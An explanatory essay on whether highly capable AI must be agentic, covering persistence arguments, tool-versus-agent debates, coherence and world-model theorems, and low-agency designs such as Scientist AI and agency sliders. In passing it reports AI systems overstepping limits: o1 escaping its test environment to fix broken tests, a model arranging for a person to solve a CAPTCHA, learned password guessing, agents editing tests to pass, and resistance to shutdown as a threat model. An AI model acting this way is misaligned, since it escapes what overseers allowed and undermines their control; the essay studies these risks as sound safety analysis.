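Long tasks strongly favour systems that persist through obstacles. A system that recovers from 90% of obstacles will finish a task with 20 obstacles only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), while one that recovers from 99% will finish it 82% of the time. If training rewards finished tasks, it will reward the more persistent system nearly seven times as often.

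Evidence since 2023 fits this part of the argument. Models now finish tasks that take people about a week, and newer models keep pursuing an assigned goal under pressure that made an older model drift from it.

But a system can steer towards a goal within a task without steering towards anything beyond it. A chess engine plays towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, and Soares counts this as a degree of wanting. But the engine chooses only among legal moves. It doesn't distract its opponent or take over another computer to search for longer, and it stops pursuing checkmate when the game ends.

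Soares worries that a general-purpose agent would not stay within such limits, because a person trying to shut it down would be one more obstacle. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. The model was still working on its assigned task, so even a goal that ends with the task can lead a model to do things nobody asked for. Whether it does depends on how well training teaches the model to distinguish obstacles it should work around from limits it should respect. Anthropic's newer models mostly overstep less than its older ones while finishing longer tasks, so completing long tasks and respecting limits don't have to conflict.

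A reviewer of Soares's essay accepts the link between long tasks and wanting but suggests three ways to avoid the danger. An AI could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other wants when they conflict. Developers could shape an AI's wants so that they don't lead it to betray people in new situations. Or people could stay involved and not build systems that finish long tasks alone. Only the last would keep agency low, while the first two would make an agentic system safer.

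Keeping people involved works because a person can supply the persistence. If someone brings each new obstacle to a chatbot and carries out its advice, the person and the chatbot together "want" the outcome in Soares's sense, but the chatbot alone does not.

A task can also be hard without involving many surprises. Designing a rocket engine is harder than organising a wedding, but the designer can do much of the work from known physics, while the wedding planner has to deal with unexpected problems, such as the caterer cancelling. Soares makes a strong case that task autonomy and goal-directedness must rise with the number of unforeseen obstacles. The case is much weaker for hard tasks with few surprises, and it doesn't show that a system must pursue the same aim from one task to the next.

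### Do agents outcompete tools?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern (2016) makes two easily confused claims: that people will prefer agents to tools because agents get more done, and that agents will be more intelligent.

#### The commercial claim

The commercial claim starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about bottlenecks. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, then speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/h times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer causes half of the delay, so improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. The person's share of the time grows as the AI gets faster. If an AI takes 45 minutes to produce a report and a person takes five minutes to check it, the person accounts for a tenth of the time, but that share rises to half when the AI needs only five minutes.

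People may also stop contributing much as AI systems improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Gwern reports that by about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings.

The researcher Katja Grace has suggested that AI agents may not be radically better than people working with machines that are not agents. Chess engines no longer need a person's help, but this isn't a counterexample, because an engine that only displays its best move chooses just as well as one that plays it. Grace's suggestion is most plausible where people have information the machine lacks, such as what a client will accept, and where waiting an hour for approval does little harm.

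Gwern acknowledges that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Claude Code's users approve more actions automatically as they gain experience, which is consistent with that. These arguments are about which systems people choose to build and how much freedom they give them, so they are a good reason to expect the trend line to rise. They apply to the frontier only where speed is part of the task. For example, a trading program that has to react within microseconds can't wait for a person's approval.

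#### The intelligence claim

The other claim, which Gwern argues for, is that a system learns and reasons better when it can choose what data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. This claim is broader because it would apply even if nobody cared about speed or convenience.

Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, which lies somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether the material melted at one temperature. If the system always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten tests narrow the answer to within one degree, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If it receives results from random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand. In general, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε on a problem like this grows with 1/ε for a passive learner, but only with log(1/ε) for one that chooses its examples.

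On some problems, a passive learner may make no progress. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a recording of random movements contains hardly any examples of gripping. An arm that can try its best current strategy, observe the result and adjust the strategy will improve. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games but became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in those records.

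Gwern adds what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can choose to only answer questions, which makes it a tool. This allows for a tie, however, and a flat region would look like a tie on hard tasks. Gwern also grants that agents can be harder to build and need much more computing to train, so the tool might do better on a fixed budget.

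The examples also show that a system can "choose" with little agency. A program that tests the middle of the range chooses all of its own experiments, yet it fits in a few lines of code. Gwern's list of useful actions includes attention, which a neural network uses to weight some parts of its input more than others. Every chatbot uses attention, including those that only answer questions.

Many of the other actions happen while developers are building a system, not when people use it. AlphaGo had to play many games to become strong, but the finished program can name a move and stop. A developer could likewise let a training program choose its data and run experiments in simulation, then release a product that does neither.

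Reinforcement learning since 2024 has tested the intelligence claim on a large scale, because it teaches models to make decisions as they reason. Redwood Research attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Gwern was therefore largely right that learning to make decisions would improve even systems that only answer questions. But when a model solves a mathematics problem, its decisions are about what to think next, and it can make thousands of them, give one answer and stop. The knowledge it draws on still comes from pre-training, in which the model makes no decisions.

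A model that has learned to keep trying new approaches to a proof may also become more persistent when using a web browser, but nobody has yet tested this by comparing training methods. Until someone does, the intelligence claim supports two narrower conclusions. Hard problems may require a system to be goal-directed while it works on them, and some knowledge is available only to a system that acts or whose users run experiments for it.

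### Goals that nobody chose

Developers might try to build a capable system with no aims of its own and get one with aims anyway. Training strengthens whatever leads to a reward, and different aims can lead to the same rewarded behaviour. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward whenever a program passes its tests. An agent that aims to make the program work and one that aims to make the tests pass will behave identically as long as neither can tamper with the tests, so training rewards both equally. Their behaviour differs only when they become capable enough to find a way to edit the tests.

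Separately from the claim about obstacles, Soares argues that long tasks require an AI to pursue some target, but not necessarily the one its developers had in mind. In Soares's example from human evolution, early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which went along with having descendants. Aliens watching them might have concluded that they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but the invention of birth control showed otherwise. Soares expects AI systems to end up with a similarly complicated mix of wants.

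Training has already produced habits that nobody intended, such as the password guessing that Anthropic's models learned from faulty tasks. This is good evidence that outcome-based training can cause unrequested action, but such a habit is much narrower than an aim that a model pursues in every situation.

The comparison with evolution is also loose. A person has the same body and needs throughout life, so a stable want such as hunger is useful nearly every day. A model gets a different job in each training episode, so a fixed desire for any one outcome would help with some jobs and hinder others. The aims that fit every job are to do what the current task requires or to get a high score by any means. Either could make a model more coherent, but only the first would make it a better tool. Developers can also test a model for unwanted aims and retrain it, although they will miss any their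 tests don't cover.

*Aren't AIs just tools?* argues more broadly that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants this. One of its examples is an OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. Like o1's escape from its test environment, this example shows resourcefulness, which is better evidence that models are becoming more goal-directed than that they have goals nobody assigned.

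#### Goals from human text

Pre-training could also give models goals. People write most text for a purpose, so a model that predicts text well has to predict how people pursue their purposes. Gwern's original essay noted a concern that a tool's internal planning might produce dangerous drives. According to a later note, this seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, turned out to be very good at playing the part of an agent. Smaller habits, such as collecting useless keys in a grid, may also come from text.

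However, a model that can imitate many agents need not have a single aim of its own. A base model can continue a miser's letter as readily as a philanthropist's, so it has learned how goals shape behaviour without consistently pursuing any one of them. By the standard of coherence, it is one of the least agentic systems. Later training narrows its range to one character, usually a helpful assistant, and a scaffold then gives that character tools. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, hopes to avoid importing human goals by training a system to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

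These are risks of particular training methods. They are good reason to expect that systems built the usual way will be more goal-directed and take more unrequested actions than developers intend, which would raise the trend line. The frontier would rise only if every way of reaching the same capability had the same side effects, and nobody has shown that.

### Must a capable system maximise a utility function?

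Some writers have tried to derive agency from mathematics, without relying on facts about training. They start with the money pump, a series of trades that makes an agent with inconsistent preferences lose money.

Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a cent to swap a drink for one it prefers. It starts with a cup of tea. It pays a trader a cent to swap the tea for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for the tea. The agent now has its original tea but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the trades.

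The argument is that an agent can avoid all such losses only by acting as if it had a utility function, a score U for each outcome, and always chose the action with the highest expected score:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × U(o)

Here p(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and the sum runs over all outcomes. A highly capable system would not throw away money, so it would maximise some utility function. Since resources help with most goals and being switched off hinders most of them, it would probably gather resources and resist shutdown.

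The mathematics behind this is mainly a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent's preferences fit the formula if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: the agent prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which rules out the cycle of drinks.
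- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which the agent prefers.
- *Continuity*: no outcome is so good or so bad that a tiny enough chance of it still outweighs everything else.

#### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that the conclusion is nearly empty, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to each twitch it makes and 0 to anything else it could have done at that moment. Yet the robot doesn't seek resources or try to stay switched on. Maximising utility implies pursuing goals only if we also assume that the utility function is about outcomes in the world. Even the tea drinker could count as consistent if it valued the trades themselves.

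Defenders reply that training would remove such strange preferences, since it rewards results and would penalise a system that spent resources only to end up where it started. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends mostly on the claim about training, and the theorem adds little.

#### Preferences with gaps

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes an earlier step in the argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve exploitation. Some of the other results people cite do involve sure losses but constrain only an agent's beliefs, and another assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four conditions, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

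Completeness is a substantial assumption. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. Many people would still have no preference, so they have what philosophers call a preferential gap.

A trader could try to exploit the gap. The owner swaps the egg for the album, then the album for the same egg with a scratch on it. Neither swap goes against the owner's preferences, but the owner ends up with a worse egg. A rule against choosing anything worse than an option already turned down prevents this. Having given up the perfect egg, the owner refuses the scratched one and keeps the album. Thornley shows that the rule blocks every money pump against incomplete preferences. It also never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent knows which trades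 are coming, can reason ahead about them, and has transitive strict preferences. So an agent can be safe from this kind of exploitation without maximising any utility function.

#### A push rather than a proof

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that the arguments can show that goal-directed behaviour is more likely, even if they don't prove that it must occur. This seems right for an agent whose contradictory preferences keep causing it losses, because its developers, or the agent itself, have a reason to remove the contradictions. It also fits the finding that circular preferences are rarer in more capable models, though models have not been found to work harder for the outcomes they rank highly.

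The pressure on a system to be coherent depends on how much it loses by contradicting itself. A money pump works only on something that owns things and trades them over time. A chatbot that recommends tea to one user and coffee to another loses nothing. The pressure therefore acts mainly on systems that already manage resources over long periods, and it doesn't explain why a system that answers questions would have to become one.

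### Does knowing the world require acting in it?

A system can't do much without knowing how the world works, so perhaps systems that have either knowledge or agency also have the other. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved one half of this by showing that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, meaning enough information to predict the effects of actions.

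The proof concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. An action in one state leads to another state with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is a failure rate. An observer can then work out an estimate P̂ of each probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

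|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Agents that can pursue longer goals must contain more accurate models. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the model's error is at most 0.075 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.0075 for one that can handle goals of depth 10,001.

The observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it. The agent chooses between two goals for ten pushes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. Each goal requires a different first action, so that action reveals the agent's choice. A perfect agent chooses "more than r" when r is 6 or lower and "at most r" when r is 7 or higher. An observer who had never seen the door could infer from that switch that it opens about 70% of the time.

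Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on an agent in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds that they can't fully observe, and shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

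#### Why the converse doesn't follow

These theorems show that a broadly competent agent must have a world model, but not that anything with a good world model must be an agent. For example, a good taxi driver must know the city, but a street map can contain the same knowledge without being an agent.

Mathematically, a world model is a table of probabilities. Producing behaviour from it also requires a goal and a planner, a procedure that finds actions likely to achieve the goal. Without them, the table can be used to predict the results of any action, but it doesn't select one. Richens and colleagues themselves mention proposals to build "passive oracles", essentially world models, to avoid the dangers of agents.

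Even the agents in the theorem need not have lasting aims. They take a goal as input and would pursue the opposite goal just as competently, so they are highly goal-directed but not coherent across tasks.

If anything, the theorem is mildly encouraging for tools. A broadly competent agent contains the information in a world model, so learning to be such an agent is at least as hard as learning the model, and possibly much harder. In principle, developers could also extract the model from an agent and use it on its own.

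One reason for caution is that a good world model is easy to turn into an agent. Once someone adds a planner, the system can pursue any well-defined goal without further experience. Another reason is that learning the model may require action. The agent in the experiment learned from random wandering, which is enough to explore 20 states. Random wandering in a chemistry laboratory would produce very few useful drugs, so Gwern's point about choosing experiments applies again in a world that large.

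### When the frontier would rise

The arguments would raise the frontier under different conditions for each sense of agency:

| Sense | The frontier rises if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task autonomy | Surprises come faster than a person can deal with them | Repairing a failing computer network |
| Goal-directedness | The problem needs a long search that a half-hearted system would abandon | Proving a research-level theorem |
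| Coherence | Conflicting aims would waste resources that the system manages for years | Running a company |
| Unrequested action | Skill at getting past obstacles can't be separated from a readiness to get past limits | Penetrating a computer system during a security test |
| Granted autonomy | Waiting for approval makes the task impossible | Trading within microseconds |

The condition for goal-directedness probably holds most widely, because nearly any hard problem takes sustained effort. The condition for unrequested action seems least likely to hold, because Anthropic has reduced such behaviour in most of its tests while its models became more capable. The condition for coherence is harder to judge. A company run by an AI could keep a single set of aims in a written plan that its directors revise, and the model carrying out the plan would then need no lasting aims of its own.

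Many valuable tasks meet at most the condition for goal-directedness. A system that proves theorems or designs molecules may have to search very hard, but the search can end when it gives its answer.

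## Can a highly capable system be built with little agency?

Some highly capable systems, such as chatbots without tools, already have little agency. It is less clear whether such a system could replace agents on long, unpredictable jobs and, if it could, whether people would refrain from turning it into an agent.

### What existing systems give up

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, takes no unrequested actions and has hardly any task autonomy. Finding one structure in a laboratory can take months or years, while DeepMind has released AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The tradeoff is that AlphaFold is narrow, and people have to decide which proteins matter and what to do with the predictions. Its training data included about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over five decades, so AlphaFold didn't have to act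 to gain that knowledge itself.

Game programs let researchers measure how much playing strength a system loses without planning. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind published in 2017, combines a neural network that suggests moves with a search that looks ahead through many continuations. DeepMind rated the program with and without the search. In 2024, DeepMind researchers trained a chess model that never looks ahead. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should take about 91% of the points in their games.

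| Game | Without search | With search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | AlphaGo Zero's network alone: 3,055 | Full AlphaGo Zero: 5,185 | 2,130 |
| Chess | 2024 model: about 2,300 | Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, with 0.05 seconds of search: about 2,700 | about 400 |

In Go, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Its rating was still within 100 points of that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015. The chess model lost much less strength by not searching, although its opponent had very little time to search. In fast online games against people, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level.

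Both programs still depended on planning. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the results of its own searches, and the chess model learned from Stockfish's judgements of positions in 10 million games, so planning in training partly replaced planning during play. A program without search also remains coherent, since the aim of winning still explains its moves. The ratings therefore show only how much playing strength is lost by removing one ingredient of agency.

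#### Dividing up research

Research is a harder case because each experiment depends on the results of earlier ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides the work between two AI models. The Researcher chooses experiments and interprets the results, but it can't write or run experiment code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment and reports back. The study tested 20 models as the Researcher on eight AI research problems, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

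A model's score measures how efficiently it used that computing compared with the best human expert on each problem, who worked through the same Coder. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing as the experts to reach the same result.

To test whether dividing the work reduced performance, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do the whole job as a single agent. It scored 0.80 alone and 0.84 as a Researcher with a separate Coder. There was no sign of a loss from the division, but the margin of error is wide enough that it could have reduced the model's efficiency by up to 31%. Model fees were $190 per run with the division and $101 without it.

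This is good evidence that one model does not need every power a job requires, but weak evidence for tools, because the Researcher is itself an agent. It decides what to do next for up to 120 hours, keeps notes and can cancel an experiment that is going badly. The division limits what the Researcher can access, but the Researcher still needs a lot of task autonomy.

Another part of the study came closer to testing a tool. Models read the description of an experiment, along with earlier results from the same run, and predicted its score. Always guessing the previous score gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation in the experiments kept the error from falling below about 0.21. The best models closed about half the gap between these two figures. Good predictions can save a researcher from running some experiments, but a system that could only predict would still often be wrong about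 the rest.

### What the proofs of 2026 show

AI systems settled several long-open mathematical problems in 2026, some during long agent runs. The Quantum Insider reported in November that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. The system found the proof on the third day of a run.

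The result shows that a system with a lot of task autonomy can do mathematics at this level. To show that this autonomy is necessary, someone would have to give the same model the same computing budget without letting it direct its own work, and find that it failed. No one has published such a comparison alongside these proofs.

A three-day run could involve a lot of agency or very little. If the system made thousands of separate attempts and one succeeded, a simple program that repeated the same question thousands of times might have found the proof too. If each intermediate result depended on earlier ones, something had to keep track of them. An agent can do this, but so can a fixed program that keeps a list of every result an automatic proof checker accepts and includes it in the next question.

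Some answers are short but hard to find. Terence Tao noted in July 2026 that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A tool could easily print such an answer, so the question is how much directed search it takes to find one.

The proofs are therefore some evidence that hard mathematics requires goal-directedness, in the form of a sustained search. They are no evidence that it also requires coherence across tasks or unrequested action, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what the system would do with its next assignment.

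### Services, stateless systems and pipelines

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes how a society could have very capable AI without any general-purpose agent. The AI would consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One service might translate a contract, another might design a circuit, and a third might look for faults in the design. The whole collection is general because it includes services that develop new services.

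Drexler argued that even AI research could be divided among separate services. One system could propose a new design, another could train it and a third could test it, so AI would improve quickly without any single system improving itself. People would still choose the goals and decide which results to use. The drawback is that each service has information only about its own task. A service that designs a circuit without information about the product can't detect that the customer needed a different one. TasteVal suggests that good communication can prevent many such failures, though it takes extra resources.

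A *stateless* system's answer depends only on the current query, so the system can't carry out a plan over many conversations by remembering it. Most language models are stateless. Chat products make them appear to remember by resending the earlier conversation with each new message. Statelessness limits agency only if nobody stores the outputs and feeds them back in. Given a saved note that reads "next, contact the supplier", a stateless system can continue a plan as well as it could with internal memory.

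In a *pipeline*, ordinary code fixes the order of the steps. To review a medicine, one model might extract results from published trials, a second might estimate the drug's effect, and a third might write a summary. The program then stops, and no model can add a step. This works well when the designers can foresee the steps. If half the trials turn out to have used a different dose, an agent could go back and group them by dose, while the pipeline would average them all unless someone had planned for that.

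### Can low-agency parts form an agent?

Models with little agency can easily be combined into a system with a lot of it. Suppose one model lists possible actions, a second predicts the result of each, and a third ranks those results by how well they serve a goal. A short program carries out the top-ranked action, includes the result in the next query, and repeats. Each model answers a question and stops, but the whole system pursues a goal and works around obstacles until it succeeds.

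In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) define *functional agency* for whole systems as the ability to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat lacks functional agency because it can't adapt. A language model alone has a limited form of all three abilities, since it has learned which responses go with which prompts but not what its actions would cause. If the model is placed in an environment where it can try things and observe the results, the system as a whole can learn more about cause and effect.

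Some researchers argue that those who study models one at a time will underestimate both the abilities and the risks of the systems built from them. Their argument draws on research in other fields instead of new experiments, so it shows that agency can emerge in such systems but not how often it does. Functional agency concerns the choice of means to a given goal and doesn't imply that a system will come up with goals of its own.

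That distinction matters for safety. The program that solved the million-step Towers of Hanoi had a great deal of task autonomy as a whole, but ordinary code set the goal and the order of the steps. People could read that code, and no model could extend the task. If a language model instead writes the plan and revises it during the work, the goal the system follows is in text that keeps changing, so people can learn much less about what the system will do by reading the original code.

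### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for a general system with little agency is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. It is meant to explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. Bengio founded LawZero that year to build it. LawZero treats agency as a combination of affordances (what a system can do in the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, and it aims to increase intelligence while limiting affordances and goal-directedness.

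*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety. The system's core, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Given the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for example, it might return 0.05.

#### Explaining text instead of imitating it

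The developers of Scientist AI would convert its training text into two kinds of record before training, to keep the Predictor from picking up goals by imitating human text. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems would become statements of fact. Everything else would become a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For instance, a claim on a flat-earth website would be recorded as the fact that the website made it.

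The Predictor then has to explain these records. Whenever someone makes a claim, one of the possible causes it must consider is that the claim is true. Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of working before anyone reports on it, and that a given doctor would praise it 80% of the time if it worked and 20% of the time if it didn't. After one doctor praises the drug, Bayes' rule gives

P(works | praise) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

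After a second, independent doctor praises the drug, the probability rises to 0.64. A system that imitated the doctors would learn to praise the drug, but the Predictor uses their praise as evidence of whether the drug works. In the same way, the Predictor tries to explain a fictional robot's plea not to be switched off rather than imitate it.

This depends on the truth being a good explanation of what people write. Bengio and colleagues argue that it usually is, because one fact can explain what many people say in many places. But a popular myth also produces many similar claims, and people repeating what they hear may explain those claims just as well as the claims being true. Bengio and colleagues present their view as an assumption that needs testing.

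#### Training that ignores consequences

An accurate predictor can still steer events. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then loses it on purpose.

To remove this incentive, developers finalise the dataset before training begins. They may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, which also rules out choosing between saved versions by how well they worked in use. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

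Bengio and colleagues express this idea as a symmetry. Let σ be any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged. A predictor Q is *consequence-invariant* if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ, where y is the statement in question and x is the context. They illustrate this with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The published forecast affects the outcome, so a forecast of "70% up" makes a move up 70% likely. A predictor that wanted the number to stay near 10 could forecast "up" whenever it was below 10 and "down" whenever it was above. Every forecast would be accurate, and the number would drift to 10.

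Up and down are interchangeable in this world, so σ can swap them. A consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 70% up at 5 must forecast 70% down at −5, so it can't pull the number towards 10 from both sides. It could still pull the number towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they have not analysed how many useful symmetries the real world offers. They also require only the training process to have the symmetry, since an imperfect Predictor will break it through ordinary errors.

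#### The safety theorem

The Predictor also acts as its own guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software asks it how much the release would raise the odds of a harm that the designers have specified. If the increase is too large, the software withholds the answer. A *dangerous* Predictor is one that would push the odds of that harm above an agreed limit even with this guardrail in place. The theorem is

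P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how far they are from the ideal answers. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply the share of dangerous Predictors in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

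The proof takes only a few lines because it relies heavily on its assumptions, mainly that R is tiny. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes, which a Predictor is very unlikely to make by accident. In their example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, which could severely harm 100 users only if the guardrail made 100 errors about each of them. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

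That number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the number is so small because its calculation treats them as independent. A single blind spot, such as never recognising slow emotional manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors had that blind spot, R would be at least 1%. The argument is much stronger for harms that need many different kinds of mistake than for harms that need the same mistake many times.

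C also has to be small. Training does not directly favour dangerous Predictors, but it might favour another property that correlates with danger. The starting assumptions and data must also be neutral, meaning that nobody has chosen them to steer the Predictor towards harm.

Even a perfect Predictor needs a guardrail that works over the long run. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, which is below the guardrail's limit, and these increases add up. After 1,000 answers the odds would be about 22,000 times higher, enough to turn a one-in-a-million risk into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume that risk doesn't build up this way.

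Nobody can compute R or C directly. The paper proposes searching for dangerous Predictors among many with similar errors. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

#### No trained system yet

The paper presents no trained system, and LawZero has not yet shown results from a trained Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail for existing models and that it has not settled on a final product.

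The project's resources are growing. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and testing core components at scale. Canada has promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

#### Would it perform as well?

In its announcement of the paper, LawZero (2026) claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is true if accuracy means closeness to the ideal Bayesian answer, as it does in the paper. But Scientist AI might still be less useful than other systems built on the same budget.

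Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. But much of recent AI progress came from reinforcement learning that rewards models for good overall results. Scientist AI instead uses the Explainer, a model that suggests statements relevant to a question, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor judges these statements individually and combines them into an answer. Training may reward the Explainer for improving predictions about the fixed dataset, so it can learn to search for good explanations.

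The Predictor can't learn by acting and seeing what works. People or other programs can run experiments, but it can learn from the results only in a later training run. This limit would matter little in mathematics, where a program can check an answer without acting in the world, but more in robotics. The rule against selecting Predictors by their consequences would also be hard for a company to keep, because dropping every version that customers disliked would break it.

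#### Predictions that change what they predict

Some questions have more than one accurate answer. Suppose that depositors leave their money in a bank if the published risk of failure is below 50%, in which case the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If the published risk is 50% or higher, they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be correct once published. The paper's condition for a forecast q is

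q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where "do" means that the Predictor takes the effect of publishing q into account. Accuracy can't decide between 5% and 90%, so the surrounding software has to choose, using explicit rules that people can audit. It might always prefer the forecast that leads to less harm. That is a sensible rule, but it means the system as a whole is steering the world.

Other questions have no accurate answer. Suppose that forecasting a traffic jam with a probability above 50% keeps drivers at home and cuts the chance of a jam to 10%, while a forecast of 50% or lower leads to an 80% chance. No published forecast can then be right, and the software would have to choose the one with the smallest error, which is 50%.

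#### Can predictions keep an agent safe?

A guardrail needs to be at least as smart as the AI systems it monitors, as Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. If Scientist AI falls behind the best agents, it will be less useful as a guardrail.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that predict the results of an agent's actions. Giving the predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety, and the benefit varied between models and settings. The guardrails also made the agents substantially more expensive to run and could reduce the number of tasks they completed. The tests used existing models rather than Scientist AI, whose predictions might be better, but they show that adding a predictor does not by itself guarantee a safer agent.

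A Predictor might also contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. The Explainer helps by writing its reasoning as statements people can read, but Bengio and colleagues accept that some knowledge might never take that form.

### Turning agency down inside a model

Another approach is to keep today's models and reduce their agency directly. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes "agency sliders" for three properties: how rigidly a model keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without asking, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. These roughly match coherence, task autonomy and goal-directedness.

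The method relies on the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it works. Researchers would record these numbers while a model was being more or less persistent, and train a probe to find the direction in which they differ. They could then push the model along that direction:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the model's internal activity at one layer, v is the direction for persistence, and α is the strength of the push along v. A second probe would measure the resulting persistence, and a controller would adjust α until the measurement matched the slider setting. A research assistant might get a high setting for working independently and a low one for rigid preferences.

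Boddy and Joseph report no experiments, so there is no direct evidence that the sliders would work. The closest precedent is a 2024 study that used similar probes to read and change a chatbot's representation of its user, including age and education. Other researchers have used related methods to make models more truthful. But finding a property inside a model doesn't guarantee the ability to control it. Arghal and colleagues could read a map from a model's internal activity, yet altering that activity at one layer did not change the model's moves.

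A convincing test would also measure capability. Suppose that at the normal setting a model solves 80% of a set of hard problems and tries ten ways around a blocked website. If it solved 79% with persistence turned down but tried only two ways around the block, the slider would have reduced agency with almost no loss of capability. If it instead solved only 50%, the slider would have reduced capability too.

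#### Legal caps

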